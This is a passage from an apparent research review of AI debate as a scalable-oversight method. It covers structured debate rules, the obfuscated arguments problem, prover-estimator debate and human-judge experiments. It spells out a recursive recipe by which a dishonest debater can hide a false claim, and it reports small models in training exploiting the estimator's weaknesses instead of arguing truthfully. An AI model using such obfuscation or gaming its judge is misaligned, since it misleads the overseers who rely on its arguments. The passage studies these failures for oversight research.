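The team changed several other rules during 2020, including who chooses where to recurse. Letting the dishonest debater choose works only if the experimenters know which debater is dishonest. Choosing a debater at random is fairer, but then the dishonest debater can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never end. Barnes and Christiano solved this by making debaters give up a small part of their score each time they choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this several times, reach the mistake, and win back more than they gave up, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points without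 finding a mistake.

An argument can mislead even when all its claims are true, so the December rules added a question to every argument: given these claims, which answer is better? The honest debater can start a new round about that question and explain why the claims don't support the dishonest answer.

Uncertain claims needed a different scoring method. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, and training teaches overconfidence. The team instead scored debaters by how much probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 points over the honest one whenever the claim is true and loses about 5.3 points whenever it is false, ending up almost 9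 points behind over 100 such claims.

### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Recursion helps only if the honest debater knows which claim to attack. Barnes had already run into this problem in 2019, when she played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She believed that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

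The honest side could have relied on the perpetual motion argument instead. But the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, and recursion was supposed to make that unnecessary.

A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can say where the error is. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano concluded that this was a general problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, but they had no solution to it.

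They also give a recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is wrong. If A is false, the wrong one is A itself. If A is true, it is "if A, then F", since a true claim cannot imply a false one. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which assertion to attack.

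The dishonest debater can defend both assertions in the same way, which produces four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess at every step reaches the false claim about once in 1,024 debates.

An argument of this kind can look much like a long honest one to a judge. In both cases, one debater says the argument is sound, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Any step the judge checks is almost certain to be correct. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano published parts of honest arguments about their physics questions. Each part contained around 30 claims but covered less than half of the argument, and the largest disagreement about a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%.

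Such a small difference can change the outcome of a long argument. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims, each with a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 29%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The evidence that dishonest debaters can do this reliably is limited. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but Barnes told Filan in 2021 that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written some examples, looked them over, and judged that a debater could become good at it with practice. She thought she might find such an argument suspicious if it was about mechanics, but would have no idea if it was about quantum physics. The honest debater could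 try to debate whether the argument is suspicious, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to prove to a layperson.

Dishonest debaters can use obfuscated arguments in free-text debates as well as structured ones, so the structured rules did not create the problem. Free text also gives them easier ways to avoid losing. The structured rules removed some of these but did not prevent obfuscated arguments.

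The problem also weakens the theoretical results. If debaters have limited computing power, debate can reliably support only those conclusions whose full argument the debaters could write out for checking, a much smaller class of problems called MA. Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers can check that many steps, they could have both debaters write out their entire arguments and use a model trained on human judgments to look for mistakes, so recursion would save them little work.

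### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could judge, so they lose the main advantage of recursion.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep recursion by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find a mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. A human judges the last subclaim.

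Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and the gain grows with the size of his error. If she named the wrong direction, she loses points. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Bob's error is measured against his later probabilities before the last round, and against the human judgment in the last round. Alice also gets an opening reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

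Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. In the older format, Bob would have to pick the false one and would usually fail. Now he can reject the answer and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing (ignoring the weights that the rules give to different rounds).

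Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice to do this against any dishonest prover. He needs probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The arguments must be divided into few subclaims at a time, because each extra subclaim multiplies the theorem's upper limit on Bob's work by more than eight.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If her answer is right but depends on ten subclaims, he can doubt each one slightly and reject the answer. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that is smaller for more stable arguments.

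For example, if 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and 10 of those 40 turn out to be wrong, there is no longer a majority in the drug's favor. If those 10 are chosen at random, each of the 40 studies has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the conclusion has a 100% chance of failing. The second probability is four times the first, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims is less stable. If each subclaim has a 10% chance of being wrong, exactly one could be wrong every time, in which case the conclusion would always fail and ρ would be 10.

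Under the theorem, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 of a point for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, while the last round alone can be worth up to a full point. An advantage that small could be hard for a model to learn from. The honest physics arguments from 2020 were long and depended on many steps, so this protocol would probably handle them badly.

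Stability affects how useful the protocol is more than how safe it is. If an honest prover has no stable argument, she loses, but a dishonest prover still can't expect to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats these cases as questions to which the protocol returns no answer, and notes that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened often.

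An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes was impressed by the formal work. But she did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts.

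Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made an early attempt to train models this way. They used a small language model with about one billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) for both roles, had the players debate questions from QuALITY, and replaced the human judge with larger models. The players settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, rather than on truthful arguments.

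Guan and Hou conclude that honesty can be the best strategy in theory without models learning it in training, and they don't think small model size fully explains the failure. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. It used one very small model for at most 100 rounds of training, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the original game it earns whatever the prover loses. We can infer little from the result about how more capable models would do, and nothing about human judges.

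### What structure asks of the judge

A structured debate gives the judge less to read, which should suit crowd workers. But Barnes called the rules "somewhat complicated" in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (August 2020). Judges have to know what a concession means and that they should treat unchallenged claims as true. A practised judge can learn this once and use it for months, but someone who judges a single debate may spend longer learning the rules than judging.

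Judges also lose context. This hardly matters in the prime-number debate, because the last claim makes sense on its own, but a final claim about "the displacement" may be impossible to judge without knowing what the debaters said about it two rounds earlier. The rules help a little by letting debaters label a piece of text with a number and refer back to it, and the judge can trust that the system reproduces the text correctly. But looking up earlier text takes time, which reduces the time recursion saves.

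The judge must also trust that the debaters played well in the parts of the debate that never reached the final round. Barnes told Filan that a transcript should not necessarily convince its reader. A judge who finds only one prime between 5 and 10 has not counted the primes up to 20, so the verdict supports "eight" only if the debaters would have challenged any other mistake. Debaters probably need more practice for structured debate, because a missed objection can count as agreement, whereas an honest debater who misses one in free text may still win on another point.

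A single wrong verdict also decides the whole debate, so dishonest debaters gain a lot if they can steer the recursion towards a topic that confuses judges.

It is unclear whether the benefits of structured debate outweigh these drawbacks. The cleanest test would use the same questions and equally good debaters in both formats, and randomly assign judges from one pool to free-text or structured debates. OpenAI's team did not run this test, and neither of its two reports gives judge accuracy for either format. Barnes's 2020 advertisement describes a plan to test structured debates on crowd workers but contains no results.

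The later experiments with human judges by Parrish, Michael, Khan and their colleagues used debates without recursion or cross-examination, and none of them compared free text with a structured format while keeping the judges the same. The claim that structure helps human judges therefore rests on theory and on what OpenAI's researchers noticed while testing their own rules.

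## Do short written arguments help crowd workers answer correctly?

In 2022, researchers at New York University ran two experiments that, unlike OpenAI's, have accuracy figures. In both, judges saw short written arguments for two competing answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Excerpts from the source text did improve accuracy in the first experiment, the only one that tested them separately.

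### One argument for each answer

For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork. The writers read stories of about 5,000 words from a draft of QuALITY and defended one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters, or about 85 words, and came with one to three snippets, word-for-word excerpts of up to 250 characters each. The arguments for the two answers were independent, so neither responded to the other.

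Writers earned $18 per story, plus a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Nobody told the writers which answers were correct, although someone who had read the whole story could presumably tell in most cases.

One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he didn't realise people in an upmarket bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer argues that Si has no interest in status symbols and wants only enough money for necessities. In one of the supporting snippets, though, Si wishes for "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward". An opponent could have pointed out that wanting a better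 present isn't very humble, but this format didn't allow replies.

The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored at least 90% on a short reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the rest of the material, which always included the whole story. A typical reader would need about 20 minutes to read it all, so judges could only skim or search. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story.

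Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions: the story alone, the story with snippets, and the story with snippets and arguments. Workers rotated through all three but never judged the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

### Snippets helped and arguments did not

The researchers had chosen wrong answers that were tempting in one of two ways. Some had fooled most people who saw the story only briefly, and others were the most plausible wrong answer according to people who had read it all. About half of the wrong answers met both criteria. Judge accuracy was as follows:

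| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding arguments then lowered it by about 2 to 5 points, but judges were still slightly more accurate than with the story alone. Across all the questions, accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with snippets, and 70% or 71% with snippets and arguments.

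Parrish and colleagues give no significance test for the drop and conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. But the experiment was large, with 1,472 questions in the published data and about 4,400 judgments per condition. If these judgments were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 2 points. The real margin is wider because the same workers judged many questions, but the experiment should still have detected a benefit of 10 points.

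The debaters helped judges by selecting evidence, but not by explaining what it meant. Writers on each side picked the snippets they thought would persuade a judge. Some of the gain may also have come from the links, which showed hurried judges where in the story to look.

The workers may not have read the arguments closely. Half of them answered within 54 seconds when they had snippets, and within 57 seconds when they also had arguments. Two full-length arguments contain about 170 words, which take roughly 40 seconds to read at normal speed. Workers who spent only three seconds longer must have skimmed the arguments, or read them instead of looking at the story and the snippets.

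About one task in ten was a catch trial, an easy question designed to expose workers who weren't trying. In the conditions with snippets, the wrong answer in a catch trial came with a snippet or argument from a different question. Workers who got fewer than 60% of these trials right, after at least five attempts, could not continue. Only 6.2% of workers failed, and the median score was 88.9%, so the workers were not simply careless. But noticing an irrelevant snippet is much easier than weighing two plausible arguments, so the catch trials don't show that workers weighed the arguments.

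Parrish and colleagues also surveyed workers who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition. Of the 91 who replied, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

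Ignoring the arguments was a reasonable strategy, because half of them defended a wrong answer and workers learned after every task whether they had answered correctly. The researchers had not intended this, and they wondered whether deliberately showing people misleading text might be the wrong approach. They also pointed out that language models already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when nobody has warned them.

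The arguments did influence some verdicts. For every ten extra words in an argument, workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer. Arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than arguments for wrong ones, so length wasn't a useful clue to which answer was correct. Each additional snippet raised the likelihood by 4.2 points. The number of snippets may have been a more sensible clue, if correct answers tend to have more evidence behind them.

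### Adding counter-arguments

Arguments written independently don't include rebuttals, which may be what makes debate work. The researchers raised this possibility and tested it later the same year in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired new writers (10 according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix) to attack the arguments from the first experiment. A writer defending the correct answer earned 20 cents for each judge who chose it, and a writer opposing it earned 75 cents for each judge who didn't.

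For example, one question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The dishonest side first argues that the ship's masters "are probably bounty hunters", since they want live captives. The honest side counters that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and that the masters want to study the humans. In its own counter-argument, the dishonest side calls the honest argument deceptive and repeats that the masters are likely to be bounty hunters.

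The judges were also different. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, favouring people with relevant work experience, such as teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. These judges had five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. They were closer to practised judges than the Mechanical Turk workers were, but they still couldn't ask the debaters anything.

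Judges answered each question twice, once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. For comparison, they judged other questions with snippets but no arguments. They had access to the story throughout. They answered on a seven-point slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, and the middle position meant abstaining.

The researchers also changed the payment for abstaining. Answering was worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure under the first payment scheme, and at least 75% sure under the second.

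| Payment scheme | Material besides the story | First judgment: right / wrong / abstained | Second judgment: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets | 74.8% / 17.1% / 8.0% | 74.8% / 17.5% / 7.7% |
| Answer if 60% sure | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% / 20.4% / 6.8% | 72.2% / 20.7% / 7.1% |
| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets | 63.3% / 13.7% / 23.0% | 66.7% / 13.7% / 19.6% |
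| Answer if 75% sure | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% / 13.3% / 26.1% | 64.7% / 13.3% / 22.0% |

Under the 60% scheme, judges did slightly worse with arguments. They were right 2 to 3 percentage points less often, wrong about 3 points more often, and more often confident in a wrong answer. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. However, the test's degrees of freedom imply that it compared only 13 judges, so it had little power and can't rule out a small harm or a small benefit.

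The counter-arguments made almost no difference. Under the 60% scheme, accuracy with arguments fell from 72.8% to 72.2% after judges read the counter-arguments. Under the 75% scheme, it rose by 4.1 points, but it also rose by 3.4 points when judges saw only snippets, so nearly all of the gain must have come from extra snippets or a second look at the story.

### What happened when judges could abstain

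An overseer may prefer no verdict to a wrong one. If a developer trains a model on judges' verdicts, a wrong verdict rewards the model for a false answer, but the developer can discard an abstention. It therefore matters whether judges know when they are likely to be wrong.

At first, the judges abstained less than they should have. Under the 60% scheme, an answer given with full confidence earned 60 cents if it was right and cost 60 cents if it was wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. Some judges told Parrish and colleagues that they didn't like to seem indecisive, and others thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers cut the reward for a confident right answer to 45 cents and the penalty for a confident wrong one to 55 cents, and raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents. They also assured judges that nobody would lose the job for abstaining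 too often.

Abstentions roughly tripled, and wrong answers fell from 17–21% to 13–14%. But judges also abstained on many questions they would have answered correctly. Accuracy on the questions they did answer, which shows how well they chose when to abstain, rose from about 78% to 82–83% with arguments and from about 81% to the same level with snippets alone.

The small disadvantage of reading arguments disappeared under the higher stakes. The arguments may have led judges to some wrong answers that they only weakly believed, and the judges may have abstained on these questions once the penalty for mistakes rose. However, the researchers introduced the 75% scheme after the 60% scheme, so the judges also had more practice by then. The experiment can't separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of practice.

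Even with the stronger incentive, judges were wrong on about one in six of the questions they chose to answer. Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment. When verdicts given with less than 75% confidence were discarded from debates judged from a finished transcript, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain why confidence was a better guide in one of them.

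### Why the arguments may not have helped

The researchers called the single-turn result a case study of limited scope and thought explanations would probably help people with some tasks. The two-turn paper goes further and concludes that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, though it might be for highly technical ones. That conclusion was too broad, since Michael et al. and Khan et al. later found that debate did help on questions from the same dataset. Something about the 2022 experiments must have kept debate from helping, and their data rule out some explanations better than others.

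Most of the evidence suggests that lack of time doesn't explain why the arguments didn't help. While people were still writing the single-turn arguments, a separate group of 55 workers judged them under limits of 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Accuracy barely changed with the limit and was slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. Workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate, and most finished before the 90 seconds were up. The freelancers in the two-turn experiment had five minutes, and arguments didn't help them either.

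The workers may still have hurried because of how they were paid. They earned 40 cents per correct answer, so raising accuracy from 65% to 75% added only 4 cents per task on average. The researchers expected a worker with 65% accuracy to earn $16.40 an hour, or about 14 cents every 30 seconds. A worker who spent an extra 30 seconds on a question to get that improvement would therefore earn less per hour than by moving on to the next one. A longer time limit doesn't change this incentive, and neither experiment compared payment per task with payment by the hour.

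Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments did not help. In the two-turn experiment, members of the research team read four of the stories and rated the arguments about them. Every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong answers, clearly responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. The questions may have been a bigger problem. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and the raters thought both answers were somewhat defensible. A good argument for the wrong answer may then be hard to refute because it is partly right.

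The two-turn experiment shows that adding one rebuttal is not enough, but it did not test whether expecting a rebuttal deters writers from making misleading claims. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters lie less when they know the judge can always ask for another round. The opening arguments in the two-turn experiment came from the first experiment, whose writers had no reason to expect a reply, so counter-arguments written months later could expose misleading claims but not deter them.

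In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, language-model judges were equally accurate after one turn of debate and after two, so a chance to rebut added little. The experiment also compared one-turn debate with double consultancy, which looks identical to the judge when there is only one turn. Judges were more accurate with the models trained to debate. Competing against an opponent during training seems to have improved the arguments, even though the opponent could never reply.

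Judges in the 2022 experiments could not ask questions, and neither experiment tested whether this mattered. The lack of questioning is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because Khan and colleagues found that judges who read finished transcripts were as accurate as judges who could question the debaters. The amount of text might matter more. Khan's transcripts had up to 900 words, while the two arguments in the single-turn experiment totaled at most about 170 words, plus snippets. However, the counter-arguments added text without any clear benefit, which is weak evidence that length was not the main problem.

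The most plausible explanation is that the judges could open the story, which Michael and colleagues think may have led them to pay little attention to the arguments. In the example of the alien ship, the debaters disagree about whether the story contains any bounty hunters. A judge who can search the text for the word "bounty" doesn't need to work out which debater is more trustworthy, as a judge with only the debaters' arguments and quotes would.

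*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found people behaving in the same way when they used an AI system that checks factual claims. In early trials, participants could read the system's source documents for as long as they liked, and they often ignored its verdicts and explanations altogether, so the researchers changed the task to make people look at them. In the main experiment, 208 crowd workers overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful source of information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. What they considered useful may differ from what improved their decisions.

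*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) measured how accurately people checked claims with the help of retrieved passages, written explanations, or both. Adding an explanation to the passages did not significantly improve accuracy. Showing people both an explanation of why a claim might be true and one of why it might be false worked no better than showing them the passages. Compared with a single explanation, seeing both sides made people more accurate when the single explanation was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right.

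These results conflict less with the later successes of debate than they seem to, because the experiments made different comparisons. Khan's judges had no evidence without debate, and with it they had arguments and verified quotes. Parrish and colleagues tested how much arguments helped judges who already had the snippets and the story. Much of the benefit of Khan's debates may have come from the quotes. When human judges in those debates chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was that the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing quotes badly.

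A direct test would give one group of judges the same arguments and snippets, give another group only the snippets, and compare the two groups without letting either open the story. The pilot for the two-turn experiment came close. Its 32 judges gave their first two verdicts without the story and without a time limit, some with arguments and some with snippets alone. Parrish and colleagues report how long those verdicts took, but not how many were correct.

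## What changes when judges are practised and can question the debaters?

After the null results of 2022, Michael and colleagues at New York University hid the story from the judges, hired competitive debaters, allowed longer debates, gave judges months of practice and let them question both sides. This time debate helped. In their 2023 results, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues found the same 10-point gap in 2024 with language models as debaters. Michael's team changed so much at once that it is hard to tell which change led to the better result.

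### Pilots with a silent judge

The NYU team developed its format through pilots in autumn 2022, first among the researchers and then with members of the university's debate team. In some pilots the judge said nothing, and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters couldn't tell whether the judge had accepted a rebuttal, so an opponent could bait them into arguing the same point again. Judges sometimes had a basic misunderstanding that nobody corrected. Honest debaters also tended to stop too soon because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

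Michael and colleagues let judges speak because of what they saw in these pilots, but they give no accuracy figures for the pilots, so we can't tell from them how much this improved accuracy.

The team also tried different limits on the length of each turn. Debaters often didn't fill longer turns, and shorter ones made it hard to make a complete argument, so the team settled on 750 characters, about twice what OpenAI had allowed in 2019. After simultaneous opening statements, debaters responded one at a time, which made the argument easier to follow.

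### A debate about a Russian spy

In the final format, the judge reads the question and both answers, then gives a probability for each. Because the story is fiction, the judge has little basis for choosing between them at this point, and in 91% of debates the initial probabilities were between 45% and 55%. After the opening statements, the judge can write up to 750 characters of questions and comments and must give new probabilities, which both debaters can see. The judge then ends the debate or asks for another round.

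One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in a story called "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The honest debater opened with a passage in which the police have found a cache of arms and the arrested Cubans say "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that he favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge assigned a 70% probability to the wrong answer, complained that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention arms, and also asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov.

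The honest debater pointed out that the quote did mention arms, and added a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. The judge apologised, moved to 60% for the correct answer, and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater then quoted a scene in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he has taken from the Cubans in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate at 99%, noting that all of this evidence came later in the story than the other side's and that the dishonest debater had not contested it.

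The judge based the first verdict on a misreading, which the honest debater could correct only because the judge had written it down. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often that happens. In a human consultancy on the same question, the judge did not reach the correct answer.

### The judge's score

The judge's score depends on the final probabilities and the length of the debate:

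score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer at the end, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately gets −1. The judge of the Pashkov debate could have stopped after any of three rounds:

| Judge stops after | Probability given to the correct answer | log₂(p) | Penalty for extra rounds | Score |
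|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statements | 30% | −1.74 | 0 | −1.74 |
| Second round | 60% | −0.74 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Third round | 99% | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

Exaggerating confidence lowers a judge's expected score, as it does for debaters under the logarithmic score in structured debate. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of only 1% scores −6.64 before the penalty.

The penalty for each extra round stops the judge from asking for more rounds until the debaters have quoted most of the story. It is small enough that a judge who is 90% sure should continue if another round would raise that to 92%. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer. It included no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise argue badly to finish sooner. The team paid everyone by the hour and used scores only to rank them on leaderboards.

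### What the judges gained from an opponent

The main comparison is between 154 debates and 96 consultancies, all between people. The 10-point gap in accuracy between the two formats was barely significant (p = 0.04), with a rough 95% confidence interval from about zero to 20 points.

Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0, so Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies. The difference is smaller in characters, about 3,600 for an average debate and 4,000 for an average consultancy, because debaters wrote more per round.

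Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with evidence.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely after debates, with an average gap of 11 percentage points, compared with 17 after consultancies. They were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

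This overconfidence lowered their scores. The average score in debates was −0.89, or roughly −0.8 without the penalty for extra rounds. If judges had picked the same answers but reported 84% confidence every time, they would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty. In consultancies the average was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by reporting 50% confidence and stopping immediately.

Some judges did much better than others. The top two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. But the 154 debates were shared among up to 19 judges, or only about eight each, so some perfect records could be luck. The team's statistical model implies smaller differences in skill, with a judge one standard deviation above average being right in about 90% of debates and a judge one standard deviation below in about 80%.

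### Why judges still made mistakes

The researchers read every debate in which the judge chose the wrong answer and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. Most commonly, the honest debater used evidence poorly. In 38% of these debates the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition.

In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped too early. Usually the judge ended the debate after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In the other cases, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately, so nobody could respond to the new reasoning. The percentages are consistent with 24 mistaken debates, so this group would be only eight. If all eight had ended correctly, accuracy would have been about 90%.

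The scoring rule should have encouraged these judges to continue. The researchers suspect that judges also weighed the time and effort of another round against continuing. They suggest requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of sides.

In consultancies, the judge's most common problem was failing to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of mistakes. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Practice could help, and the team held regular feedback sessions to share tactics. Judges learned to ask a consultant to extend a quote by particular lines, to request passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned, and to present their own best case for the other answer so that the consultant had to disprove it. Consultants also learned that when asked for evidence against their answer,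 they could say the story contained none.

### The null result with GPT-4

The team also ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies with the 2023 version of GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, so having an opposing debater did not measurably help them.

GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. Judges found that asking it to summarise the whole story could make it reveal the truth.

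Michael and colleagues note that when the more skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. If this pattern continues, debate will become more useful as AI systems become more persuasive. However, neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one, so the pattern could be due to chance.

### Uneven data collection

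The researchers developed parts of the experiment while it was running. They collected debates from February to August 2023, but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July. Some participants also left and others joined during those months.

This could have affected the results in either direction. By the time consultancies began, many participants were experienced at debating and judging debates, which may have helped consultancy judges. But they had to learn consultancy from scratch. When the team adjusted for differences between judges, the result was still significant, though only just (p = 0.0487). This adjustment doesn't account for changes in who debated or for improvement over time.

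Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team who both debated and judged, and they presumably knew what the experiment was meant to test. The study alone is therefore only moderate evidence that debate is better than consultancy. It is more convincing together with the 2024 experiment, which assigned conditions more carefully and found the same gap.

### Hired judges and model debaters

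Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for both debaters. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the version that a second copy of the model rated most persuasive. This made GPT-4-Turbo a much stronger debater than the plain GPT-4 of the year before.

The researchers recruited the judges through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. The judges spent a week on 24 easy questions, seeing the correct answer after each, and a second week on 24 hard questions, for which they did not see the answers. The researchers used the second week to choose which 21 of the 30 judges to keep. Those 21 then spent one to two hours on an online game that teaches people to state their confidence accurately. After training, the judges were not told whether their verdicts were right, whereas the NYU judges were.

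Over the next five weeks, the researchers ran seven pilot experiments with 2,362 judgments. They changed the models, the prompts and the length of the arguments. One pilot compared arguments of 80–110 words with arguments of 300–350 words. Another gave consultants twice as many words as each debater, to test whether debate had been doing better only because its transcripts were longer. Accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments, and debate did better than consultancy in every pilot that included both.

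In the main experiment, judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy. The experiment used 47 new questions and produced 953 judgments over four weeks. Judges working alone were 60% accurate, but in a later experiment with 24 questions, so some of the 28-point gain from debate may be due to differences in question difficulty.

The judges' mistakes resembled those at NYU. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen quotes badly, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. In 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges could not stop a debate too early, because every debate had three rounds.

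### Does it help to ask questions?

The main experiment also tested interaction separately from the other changes. It had four conditions:

| Condition | Who comments between rounds | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Human judge |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | The same human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | The same human judge |

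Every judge worked in all four conditions, on different questions, and the researchers varied which question a judge saw in which condition. The two kinds of debate had the same judges, pool of questions, model debaters and number of rounds, but in interactive debates the judge could write a comment after each of the first two rounds.

Khan and colleagues report identical accuracy in static and interactive debates. This surprised them because judges in interactive debates can speak, and so can direct the debate towards whatever still seems unclear.

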